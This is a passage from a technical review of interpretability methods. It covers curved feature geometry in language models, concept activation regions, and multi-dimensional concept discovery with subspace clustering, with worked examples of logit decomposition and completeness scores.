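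Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions off the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. They did not compare the plane with the best single direction in it, but one coordinate does not determine an angle, so both dimensions seem to matter. This evidence covers only two carefully chosen calendar concepts, and the researchers say they do not know why they found so few other interpretable features of this kind.

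### Curved features since 2025

Later studies found more shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models represent different kinds of information about time and found circles, lines and clusters. These shapes stayed the same across model families and sizes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found that the circle of months also undulates in a third dimension.

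In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) report a map of the night sky in most of the open models they examined, all with around 100 billion parameters. On objects left out of the fitting, the map captured 65–85% of the variance in most models, and the median position error was as low as 12–21 degrees. They believe it is the first known irreducible feature that is both curved and high-dimensional. These figures show that researchers can read the map from the activations, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

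Two results from 2026 complicate the account of the calendar circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around the circle of months. When the researchers copied the intermediate result from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but the circle for the answer does not appear at that token until layers 22 to 25.

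Engels and colleagues called the circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, which now looks too strong. Their measurements still hold, because their interventions changed the day at the token that names it, where Feucht and colleagues also find a circle. Llama represents the sum on several smaller circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Each takes up two dimensions, so the new result doesn't favour single directions either.

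In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether positions between two days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but the shifts for clock times were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44–60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

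When a prompt left the model uncertain between two days, the activation stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, by 21–27% for an even split. These prompts therefore also left the gaps between days empty. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, arranged like the spokes of a wheel.

This interpretation conflicts with that of Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026). In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they steered along a curve through the seven days and observed that behaviour changed smoothly. They intervened at a late layer, where activations translate fairly directly into outputs. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 on the same prompts, the output changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly in between. Part of this pattern comes from the model's scores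 for the day names, which are already discrete.

Days may also be an unusually favourable case for finding discrete states. Colour and temperature are continuous, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that steering along curves for these concepts produced smooth, predictable changes. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts for future work.

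If the days of the week do lie along spokes, they are a weaker example of irreducibility than they first seemed. Seven single directions, one for each day, with length indicating confidence, would describe the representation quite well. The definition, taken literally, would also classify seven exact points on a circle as a mixture, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

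### Concept activation regions: giving up linearity

A circle or sphere still fits inside a linear subspace of a few dimensions. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) also allows for concepts where no flat boundary separates examples that have the concept from examples that don't. In the paper's example, a network distinguishes zebras, tigers, lions and cows. If the network places zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so a linear head can classify all four. But no straight line separates the two striped animals from the two plain ones, so TCAV could not find an accurate vector for "striped".

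A concept activation region is the part of activation space where examples of the concept predominate. As in TCAV, the user supplies examples with and without the concept. The concept density at an activation h is

ρ(h) = mean closeness of h to the positive examples − mean closeness of h to the negative examples,

where closeness falls with distance. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar mark out the region with a support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary and needs to keep only some of the examples. The TCAR score of a class is the share of its examples that fall inside the region.

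The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in the later layers. TCAR scores also correlated more strongly with the share of each class that shows the concept, at 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

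The comparison of scores favours TCAR, which estimates how common a concept is within a class. TCAV estimates whether the concept raises the class score, which may not depend on a property even if all members of the class share it. In the example with four animals, suppose the zebra logit is the sum of the two coordinates. Zebras then score 2, lions and cows 0, and tigers −2, so stripes do not raise the score. The TCAR score for zebras and stripes would still be 1 because all zebras have stripes.

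Without a concept vector, the method has no directional derivative and no projection that could contribute to a logit. It can produce a heatmap whose values account for the concept density, but it cannot divide the class score among concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues object that it cannot measure a concept's relevance to the prediction and can only check concepts that someone has already named.

### The case for single directions

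When a layer feeds into a linear head, the score of one class depends on the activations only along a single direction, that of the class's weight vector. With the weights (3, 1, −1), for example, the activations (2, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0) both contribute 7 to the logit. Their difference lies in the plane of the first two channels but does not affect this class, so a concept that covers the whole plane contains more than the explanation needs. This argument holds for one class at a time. For another class with weights (0, 2, 1), the same activations contribute 2 and 8, so a concept shared by many classes may need the whole plane. The argument would also make every concept except the weight vector unnecessary. That vector accounts for the whole logit apart from the bias, but a user learns from it only that the image looks like the predicted class, such as a zebra.

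Single directions also have a good empirical record. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions in language models for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, political leaning, and latitude and longitude. Lee and colleagues distinguish the strong hypothesis that networks represent all features as directions from the weak hypothesis that they represent some features this way. The circles are counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. The weak one is hard to refute, and success with one feature or model does not guarantee success with another. The theoretical arguments in their review apply only to the last layer.

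Some concepts that seem to need a more complicated shape may just be badly chosen. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When the probes were instead trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. Even Crabbé and van der Schaar used flat boundaries in their medical example, and detected five grades of prostate cancer with 90–100% accuracy.

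A single direction is also easier to inspect and steer. A user can rank images or texts along it and look at the highest-ranked ones, or strengthen the concept by adding the vector to the model's activations. For instance, when researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote about the bridge. To steer with a plane, the user also has to choose a point in it, and the experiments on days suggest that some points between the days have no meaning.

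According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that one layer can store as directions, in a form later layers can easily read, grows exponentially with the number of neurons, provided that few features are active at once. Engels and colleagues prove a similar result for subspaces, but the exponent in their lower bound shrinks with the square of the subspace's dimension. If this bound is close to the true capacity, training should strongly favor using as few dimensions per feature as possible.

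A large enough set of directions can also span any subspace and leave the same remainder, so a completeness measure based on the span cannot distinguish the set from the subspace. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model decides where to break a line of text, found that discrete features and a continuous curve can sometimes be equivalent descriptions of the same mechanism. But it also describes the many discrete features as "a kind of complexity tax" on the person interpreting the model. A list of seven directions for the days of the week may be complete, but it does not show that the directions share a plane or that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday.

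## Multi-dimensional concept discovery: concepts as subspaces

If one concept can vary in several ways, a discovery method has to look for planes and larger subspaces as well as single directions. MCD, the subspace method of Vielhaben and colleagues, first searches a layer's feature vectors for groups that share a subspace, without using the class scores. It then splits each new activation into one part per concept plus a remainder, and multiplies each part by the class weights to get its contribution to the logit. The search works at any layer, but dividing the logit this way requires a linear head, so MCD computes these contributions only for the last layer before pooling.

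### Grouping feature vectors that share a subspace

MCD starts with a random sample of feature vectors from images the user selects. The images can come from one class, several classes, or the whole training set.

Ordinary clustering is a poor way to find subspaces because it relies on distance. The vectors (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0, 0) both lie in the plane of the first two axes, although they are about 8.5 apart. The vector (0, 1, 0, 0) also lies in that plane, but it is only 1 away from (0, 1, 1, 0), which lies outside it.

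MCD therefore uses sparse subspace clustering, a technique that Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, applied to tasks such as sorting tracked points in a video by the object they move with. The technique exploits the fact that a vector in a d-dimensional subspace is normally a weighted sum of just d other vectors from the same subspace. For each feature vector φᵢ, it looks for coefficients r that

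minimise Σⱼ |rⱼ|, subject to φᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼφⱼ and rᵢ = 0.

The condition rᵢ = 0 prevents a vector from representing itself. Minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values is easy and tends to set most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of vectors. Minimising the number of non-zero coefficients would be more direct, but it is computationally intractable in general.

Suppose the sample consists of (3, 1, 0, 0), (1, 2, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0). The third vector is the sum of the first two, and the fifth is twice the fourth. The fourth and fifth do not help represent the first three, because they would add activity in the third channel. Each vector therefore gets non-zero coefficients only for others in its own subspace.

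MCD then turns the coefficients into a graph. Each feature vector is a node, and the link between nodes i and j has weight |rᵢⱼ| + |rⱼᵢ|, so two vectors are linked if either one helps to represent the other. In the example, this gives a group of three nodes and a separate group of two. Real graphs also have weak links between groups, so MCD applies spectral clustering. It uses a few eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each node coordinates, which place strongly linked nodes close together, and then runs k-means on those coordinates. The number of clusters can be preset or read from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of the matrix. Vielhaben and colleagues mostly choose the number that gives their completeness score a target value.

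Feature vectors from a trained network never fit a few subspaces exactly, so MCD uses a variant called elastic net subspace clustering, which tolerates small errors in the representation and can handle larger samples than the original algorithm. Its main setting balances using few coefficients against robustness to noise. Vielhaben and colleagues set it to 10, the value with the shortest computation time, and found that values between 5 and 50 gave similar results. The method still takes a lot of computation because in principle every vector has a coefficient for every other, so Kumar and Ahuja used at most 10,000 feature vectors per class when they tested MCD.

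Before clustering, MCD also removes outliers. A vector that needs large coefficients is hard to build from the others, so the method drops vectors whose summed coefficients exceed the 75th percentile and repeats the fit with the rest. This seems to discard about a quarter of the sample. Vielhaben and colleagues criticise ACE's filters as rules of thumb. Their own threshold is also a rule of thumb, but MCD assigns anything the final concepts don't cover to the remainder.

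### From a cluster to a subspace

A cluster is only a list of feature vectors from particular images. To get a concept that also applies to new images, MCD runs PCA on the members of each cluster and keeps the first few directions as the basis of the concept subspace.

Concepts can have different numbers of directions. MCD estimates this number, the cluster's intrinsic dimension, with a rule published by Fukunaga and Olsen in 1971, which counts the PCA directions whose variance exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest. A cluster that varies in only one way gives a single direction, so MCD can still return the single-direction concepts that earlier methods used.

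Vielhaben and colleagues do not say whether the PCA in this step subtracts the mean, as standard PCA does. If it does, the concept can miss what all members of a cluster have in common. For example, the members of a cluster made up of (5, 1, 0, 0), (5, 2, 0, 0) and (5, 3, 0, 0) differ only in the second channel, so standard PCA returns (0, 1, 0, 0) and leaves out the strong first channel they share. PCA without the subtraction would include it. The choice matters less for concepts with dozens of dimensions, which may include the shared direction anyway.

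Finally, MCD treats the orthogonal complement of the span of all concepts as one additional concept. The concepts and this complement together span the whole activation space, so no part of an activation is left out.

### Splitting an activation and its logit

An example with four channels shows how the split works. Concept A is the plane spanned by the first two axes, and concept B is the line along (0, 1, 1, 0). Together they span the first three axes, so the remainder is the fourth axis. The pooled activation is φ = (3, 2, 1, 2), the class weights are w = (1, 2, 1, −1), and the bias is zero.

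Only B reaches the third channel, so B's part of the activation must be (0, 1, 1, 0). A has to supply the rest of the first two channels:

(3, 2, 1, 2) = (3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 2).

Since the head is linear, the dot product with w can be taken part by part. If φˡ is the part that belongs to concept l, then

φ · w = (Σₗ φˡ) · w = Σₗ φˡ · w,

and each term φˡ · w is the concept relevance of l. In the example, A contributes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, B contributes 2 + 1 = 3, and the remainder contributes −2. The sum is 6, which is the logit.

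This equality holds for any concepts, as long as the remainder is included. Kůr and colleagues treat it as a special case of a general result on exact reconstruction. Vielhaben and colleagues note that MCD's relevances reduce to ICE's when the concepts are one-dimensional, but MCD also shows users the remainder as an item of the explanation, with its own number and maps.

The same arithmetic applies at each location before pooling. Suppose that the image has two locations with the feature vectors (4, 4, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 4), whose mean is the activation above. The relevances are:

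| | Concept A | Concept B | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Location 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Mean | 5 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

Each concept's column, enlarged to the size of the picture and laid over it, is that concept's relevance map. The last column is the ordinary class activation map, so MCD splits that map into one heatmap per concept. A user can see that the second location lowers the score, entirely because of something outside the named concepts.

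MCD also produces activation maps, which show how strongly a concept is present regardless of its effect on the class. The value at a location is the length of the concept's part of the feature vector there, divided by the length of the longest feature vector in the image. At location 1, A's part is (4, 2, 0, 0), with a length of about 4.5, and the longest feature vector has length 6, so the map shows 0.75. At location 2, the remainder has the highest value, 0.67. To illustrate a concept, MCD presents the test images with the highest peak activation as prototypes. As with ICE, the user has to name the concept from these examples.

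Activation and relevance maps can disagree because two forms of a concept can be equally strong but differ in relevance. For example, the parts (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0) of concept A have relevances of 5 and 7. If A stood for "wheel", the second form of wheel would be better evidence for the class in this network. For a ResNet-50 on ten ImageNet classes, the positive part of the relevance maps had an average correlation of 0.45 with the activation maps. Vielhaben and colleagues take this moderate value as a sanity check, since relevance should be high mostly where a concept is present.

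In the worked example, a photograph of a police van, MCD returned five concepts, tentatively named "windows and livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building", and "tyres". The first two contributed most of the logit. The remainder covered mainly the background and was the only part that lowered the logit. The overlap between the first two names shows that a subspace need not match a single word.

These maps replaced the procedure in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022), an earlier version of the method. SSCCD found subspaces in the same way but measured a concept's presence by the angle between the feature vector and the subspace. This angle doesn't depend on the vector's length, so (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) count as equally good examples of A. To obtain relevances, SSCCD marked the regions where the angle was small enough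 and added up the values of an ordinary heatmap inside them. Regions of different concepts could overlap or leave gaps, so the relevances were not guaranteed to add up to the logit.

MCD's maps are also coarse because they start from the grid of the feature map. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) criticize the highlighted regions as ambiguous and block-like because the grid ignores the outlines of objects. Their version, HU-MCD, cuts the images into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained to outline objects, and uses one feature vector per segment instead of one per grid location. To avoid ACE's grey padding, it masks the area around a segment inside the network's layers, so that this area contributes little to the activations. The clustering, the PCA and the remainder stay the same. The outlines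 should be easier to read, but they come from a network other than the one under study, so the earlier objection to ACE's superpixels also applies here.

### The weight-based completeness score

A relevance belongs to one image. To describe how much of a class the concepts cover in general, Vielhaben and colleagues split the class weights instead of an activation. Let w⊥ be the part of w in the remainder. It is at right angles to everything that the concepts span, so by Pythagoras the squared length of w is the squared length of w⊥ plus the squared length of the part inside the concepts' span. The weight-based completeness score is the share inside the span:

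η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|².

In the example, |w|² = 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 and w⊥ = (0, 0, 0, −1), so η = 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Unlike the accuracy-based score of Yeh and colleagues, η needs no labelled images or learned map. Once the subspaces are known, it can be computed exactly and quickly from the class weights alone. However, it does not account for which activations occur, so Kůr and colleagues describe it as a geometric score.

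The link between η and the logit runs through the remainder. The remainder's part of the activation, φ⊥, is at right angles to everything in w except w⊥, so its relevance is φ⊥ · w⊥. The size of this relevance is therefore at most

|φ⊥| × |w| × √(1 − η).

If η is 1, the remainder contributes nothing to the logit of any image. If η is below 1, the contribution also depends on the length of φ⊥. In the example, the limit is 2 × √7 × √(1/7) = 2, and the remainder reaches it with a contribution of −2. This is a third of the logit in size, although η is 6/7, so η is not the share of the logit that the concepts explain.

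Even a randomly oriented subspace with d dimensions covers d/F of the squared length of w on average, where F is the number of channels. With 2,048 channels, 200 random dimensions would give an η of about 0.1. Adding a concept, or adding dimensions to an existing one, also never lowers the score. An η of 0.5, the target in most of the paper's experiments, is therefore more meaningful if the concepts reach it with few dimensions.

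The parts of w also give each concept a class-wide relevance, |wˡ|/|w|. In the example, w splits into (1, 1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 1, 0) for B and w⊥, so A and B each have a relevance of √2/√7 ≈ 0.53. These values are useful for ranking concepts, but they are not shares of η. Even for orthogonal concepts, only their squares add up to η, although Vielhaben and colleagues write that the values themselves do.

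When concepts overlap, even the squared lengths of the parts don't add up to |w|². Here they are 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5 instead of 7. The missing 2 is twice the dot product of A's part and B's part, and it belongs to both concepts jointly. Vielhaben and colleagues try to bound such joint terms from above and below using the principal angles between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The upper bound is correct, but the lower bound is not. A and B have only one principal angle, 45°, so the two bounds coincide and would require |w|² to be about 7.8. But the parts of w in A and B are 60° apart, because two vectors can be further apart than the subspaces they come from. This error affects neither η nor the sum of the relevances.

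### When the split is unique

Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the concept subspaces are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two of them share only the zero vector. Splitting a vector uniquely into one component per subspace requires the stronger condition that all the subspaces are linearly independent together, so that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span.

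Subspaces can be pairwise disjoint without being linearly independent. In a plane, the lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin, so they are pairwise disjoint, but their dimensions add up to three and the plane has only two. The vector (2, 1) is therefore both twice the first direction plus the second and the first direction plus the third, and the geometry gives no reason to prefer either decomposition.

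The same thing happens in the four-channel example if a concept C along (1, 1, 1, 0) joins A and B. C shares no line with either but lies in the space they span. The original split, with relevances of 5 for A and 3 for B, is still valid if C gets nothing. Another valid split gives A the part (2, 1, 0, 0), C the part (1, 1, 1, 0) and B nothing, with relevances of 4, 4 and 0. In both cases the remainder contributes −2, the sum is 6 and η is 6/7, so neither check would reveal that B's contribution is undetermined.

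According to the paper, the experiments never violated the disjointness assumption. The proposed remedy for a violation was to make the intersection of the two subspaces a separate concept. This would not help with C, because no two of its three concepts share a direction. The stronger condition, independence, probably held in the main experiments anyway. The concepts of a class had roughly 200 dimensions in total, out of 2,048, and subspaces fitted to noisy data are almost certain to be independent when their total dimension is this far below the number of channels. Independence is impossible when the total exceeds the number of channels.

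The split can be hard to interpret when independent subspaces are close together. The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) is at right angles to A, but it can only be split into −(0, 1, 0, 0) from A and (0, 1, 1, 0) from B. The relevances are −2 and 3 for a logit of 1, and A's activation map highlights a location where both of A's channels are zero. If B pointed along (0, 1, 0.1, 0), at an angle of about 6° to A, the relevances would be −20 and 21. Large contributions with opposite signs may therefore reflect a small angle between two concepts rather than conflicting evidence in the image.

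Independence also matters for finding the subspaces. Elhamifar and Vidal proved that, for independent subspaces and noiseless data, their search represents every vector using only others from its own subspace, as long as the sample spans each subspace. For subspaces that are merely disjoint, they could guarantee this only if the angles between the subspaces were large enough given how the data were spread. The angles matter because the closer a neighbouring subspace lies, the more useful its vectors become for the representation. Feature vectors from a network are noisy, and MCD uses a different variant of the algorithm, so these proofs support the approach but do not guarantee that the concepts it returns are correct.

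### Other ways to cluster, and orthogonal concepts

The split and the score work for any set of independent subspaces, so Vielhaben and colleagues could replace the clustering step and keep the rest. They call the standard version MCD-SSC. In MCD-kmeans, k-means clusters the feature vectors by distance, and PCA then finds a basis for each cluster as before. The resulting concepts can have many dimensions and any orientation, but k-means is not designed to group vectors that share a subspace.

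The second alternative is ICE with PCA, which Vielhaben and colleagues treat as a special case of their framework and label ICE/MCD-PCA. The label does not cover the most readable version of ICE, which uses non-negative factors.

The third, MCD-SSC-orth, starts from the standard subspaces and makes them orthogonal one at a time. It first picks the concept that alone gives the highest η. It then rotates each remaining candidate to be orthogonal to the concepts already chosen, adds the one that raises η most, and repeats.

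In the four-channel example, A alone has an η of 5/7 and B alone 4.5/7, so A comes first. Removing the overlap from B leaves the line along (0, 0, 1, 0). The activation now splits into (3, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), with relevances of 7, 1 and −2, so two units of the logit have moved from B to A. The sum is still 6 and η is still 6/7, because A and the new B span the same space as before.

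The order also matters. If B came first, it would keep its direction and get 4.5, and what is left of A would get 3.5. The same activation and class weights therefore allow three pairs of relevances for A and B: 5 and 3, 7 and 1, or 3.5 and 4.5. All three are complete, so the choice has to depend on which subspaces best describe the network. Making the concepts orthogonal allows their contributions to η to be added and prevents near-parallel concepts from producing huge opposing relevances. But the first concept then absorbs everything it shares with the others, which may be why the orthogonal variants in the paper's removal test seemed to find only one relevant concept.

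The later *Beyond Scalars* (2024) assumes that each concept is a curved surface in activation space rather than a subspace. It compresses the feature vectors to a few dimensions, looks for regions where they are dense, and gives every vector a probability of belonging to each concept. The method can therefore capture concepts whose shapes do not fit a flat subspace. But these probabilities are not parts of the activation, so multiplying them by the class weights would not give each concept's share of the logit.

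### Subspaces chosen for their relevance

MCD uses the class weights only after fixing its concepts, so a cluster may capture something that is common in the images but has little effect on the score. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) choose the subspaces by their relevance from the start.

They insert a "virtual layer" into the trained network. It rotates the activation a into new coordinates, which are divided into blocks, and then rotates it back. The network's output does not change, and each block is one concept subspace. If the columns of the matrix Uₖ are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span concept k, its relevance is

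Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc),

where c, the context vector, holds the network's response to each activation. With a linear head, c is simply the weight vector w. At earlier layers, Chormai and colleagues compute it separately for each image with an existing attribution method, such as one that sends the score backwards through the network. Because the blocks are orthogonal and fill the whole space, the relevances of the concepts have the same sum as the relevances of the individual channels.

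The first method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. This subspace is spanned by the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ over the images. PCA without mean subtraction uses the average of aaᵀ, so PRCA differs only in including the response c. PRCA can therefore leave out a direction in which activations vary a lot if the network does not respond to it.

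PRCA maximises relevance, which is a different aim from completeness. In the four-channel example, the best single direction has a relevance of about 8.6, more than the whole logit of 6, and the rest of the space contributes about −2.6. PRCA thus tends to separate the evidence for a class from the evidence against it. With a linear head, it can find only one direction with positive average relevance, halfway between the mean activation and the weight vector. It is therefore more useful at earlier layers, where the model's response varies from image to image.

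The second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the space into several concepts. It uses generalised means to favour subspaces that each have very high relevance in some images and that share relevance evenly among themselves. Over images, it takes the root of the mean square, which is about 5.7 for the values 8 and 0 but 4 for 4 and 4, so concepts that are strong in a few images score higher. Over concepts, it takes the square of the mean square root, which is 2 for 8 and 0 but 4 for 4 and 4, so a solution in which one concept has all the relevance scores lower. DRSA counts only positive relevance. It starts from random orthogonal subspaces and alternates small improvements with a correction that makes the subspaces orthogonal again. It may not find the best solution.

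For the class "basketball" in the older network VGG16, DRSA with four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. To test whether the network's response mattered, Chormai and colleagues replaced c with the activation itself. In tests that deleted image patches, DRSA did better than this version in five of six settings and equally well in the sixth.

Vielhaben and colleagues object that this approach requires concepts to be at right angles to each other and relies on an outside attribution method. The first is a real limitation because related concepts overlap. The second applies mainly to earlier layers, where MCD offers no exact relevances. Unlike MCD, DRSA also has no remainder. In the main tests it divided the space into four equal blocks, so each concept in the 512-channel VGG16 layer had 128 dimensions, regardless of how many it needed. Anything the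 network uses besides the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball must therefore fall within those four blocks and count towards a named concept.

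## Subspaces and single directions compared in experiments

MCD splits the logit exactly for any set of independent subspaces, so the exactness of the split isn't evidence that subspaces make better concepts than single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues tested whether they do on ten varied ImageNet classes, including "zebra", "airliner" and "police van". They compared standard MCD with its k-means and orthogonal variants, ICE's PCA directions, and ACE. They did not include ICE's non-negative factorisation.

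The network was ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure. It correctly classified 84% of the test images from these classes. For every method except ACE, the researchers chose the number of concepts in each class so that the weight-based completeness score η reached 0.5.

### The removal test and its masks

A subspace has no outline in the image, so Vielhaben and colleagues have to decide which pixels belong to each concept before they can delete concepts in a removal test. They assign each location to the concept whose activation map has the highest value there. They include the remainder in this comparison, but locations assigned to it stay in the image. They then delete concepts in order of relevance to that image. ACE doesn't provide relevance for single images, so they delete its concepts in order of TCAV score.

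This version improves on ACE's original test in two ways. It plots accuracy against the share of deleted pixels, so a method can't score better just by deleting larger areas. It also fills the gaps by inpainting, which extends the surrounding picture into the hole, whereas many earlier tests used grey patches. Inpainting makes the network's input more like a photograph, but Grobrügge and colleagues warn that it can restore some of the information the deletion was meant to remove.

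Accuracy fell after the first concept and then levelled off with both PCA directions and orthogonal subspaces. Among the other three methods, accuracy declined more steeply with standard MCD than with ACE or MCD with k-means.

A steeper drop in accuracy isn't always better. Vielhaben and colleagues point out that a single concept covering the whole object would produce the sharpest drop, yet give a user no more information than an ordinary heatmap. They therefore reject the orthogonal methods because they find only one relevant concept. This is reasonable, but it means that accuracy should fall quickly but not all at once, and the test has no way to measure whether the fall is too sudden.

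The masks also put PCA at a disadvantage. Each PCA direction has one dimension and is compared at every location with a remainder of about 1,900 dimensions, so most directions are probably never assigned a single pixel. This can't be the only reason PCA stalls, because the orthogonal subspaces stall too, even though they are as large as those of standard MCD. The relevances, which don't depend on masks, show the same pattern. For one photograph of a golden retriever, only one concept contributed notably in each of the orthogonal methods, compared with four of five in standard MCD and all three in the k-means version.

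### Five subspaces or 147 directions

Vielhaben and colleagues also want explanations to be concise, so they counted how many concepts each method needed to reach an η of 0.5. ACE has no η score, so it is not included in this comparison. The total dimensions are approximate because each is the product of the two averages in the preceding columns.

| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | Distance between concepts | Breadth, judged by eye |
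|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.19 | medium |
| MCD, orthogonal | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 | 1.57 | one broad, the rest narrow |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 | 0.83 | very broad |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 | 1.57 | one broad, the rest narrow |

The distance measures how different two concepts are, and it is calculated from the principal angles between their subspaces. After the smallest principal angle, the next is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the pair that formed the first, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. With m angles in radians, the distance is their root mean square:

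Δ = √((θ₁² + … + θₘ²) / m).

For example, the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) shares a line with the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their principal angles are 0 and 45° (0.79 radians), so their distance is about 0.56. The distance ranges from 0 for identical subspaces to π/2 ≈ 1.57 for orthogonal ones. Dividing by m makes distances comparable between pairs of concepts with different numbers of dimensions.

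The orthogonal methods have a value of 1.57 by construction, so it is not evidence about the network. Standard MCD's value of 1.19 corresponds to an angle of about 68°. Two randomly oriented subspaces of this size would be roughly 1.45 apart, so MCD's concepts overlap more than they would by chance, as expected for related parts of one kind of object. The k-means concepts, at about 48°, overlap so much that their example images were hard to tell apart.

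Vielhaben and colleagues emphasise that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD for the same completeness, but MCD needs more directions, about 212 compared with 147 for PCA. The MCD explanation is therefore shorter only if a person can understand a 44-dimensional subspace as a single concept.

We can't tell from the number of subspaces whether this is possible. A small number of concepts is useful only if the directions in each one belong together. Anyone could sort the 147 PCA directions into five blocks of about 29 and report five concepts with the same η. The table contains a similar case, where the orthogonal variant matches standard MCD in the number of concepts, their dimensions and η, but the researchers dismiss its concepts as uninformative.

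Users can't check this, because they see only heatmaps and example images, never the coordinates. The heatmaps and images are enough if the 44 directions represent forms of the same thing, such as wheels from different angles. But if the directions mix tyres, shadows and asphalt, the display could look much the same, with a plausible patch of road highlighted and one number next to it.

The evidence that MCD's subspaces belong together comes from looking at example images. The researchers judged how broad the concepts appeared in three classes, and ran no study with human participants. One of the three classes, "basketball", was not among the ten in the main comparison.

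### One architecture with two sets of weights

The results also depend on how the network was trained. Vielhaben and colleagues applied MCD to ResNet50v2, to a ResNet-50 with its original weights, and to Swin-T, a vision transformer. The two ResNets have the same layers and channels, but ResNet50v2 was trained with a multi-label loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon" (estate cars), η was 0.89 for the original ResNet-50, 0.84 for Swin-T and only 0.49 for ResNet50v2. Averaged over the ten classes, η was lower with 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 than with three in the original ResNet-50. The counts of 5 and 147 come from ResNet50v2, which is unusually hard to cover.

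The researchers conclude that the newer training gave the network a richer set of features, but they describe the concepts inconsistently. They roughly label the original network's concepts as car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. They first call these concepts narrower than those of ResNet50v2, but say the opposite in their summary.

η could also be low because the newer training leaves more of the class weight vector in directions where activations hardly vary. η ignores which activations occur, so it falls in this case even though the remainder contributes little to the differences between images. Measuring the remainder's contribution in both networks would distinguish the two causes. Without that measurement, an η of 0.89 in one network and 0.49 in another isn't enough to conclude that the first network's explanation is better.

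Swin-T has another advantage in this comparison because its last layer has 768 channels, while those of the ResNets have 2,048. With 200 random directions, η would be about 0.26 for Swin-T and 0.1 for the ResNets.

### HU-MCD: clearer outlines and a human study

Grobrügge and colleagues developed HU-MCD because nobody had measured whether people understand MCD's concepts. It replaces MCD's grid with segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM cuts 400 training images per class into the finest segments available, ignoring any that cover less than 1% of the image. The average number of segments per image determines the number of concepts, so users don't have to choose it.

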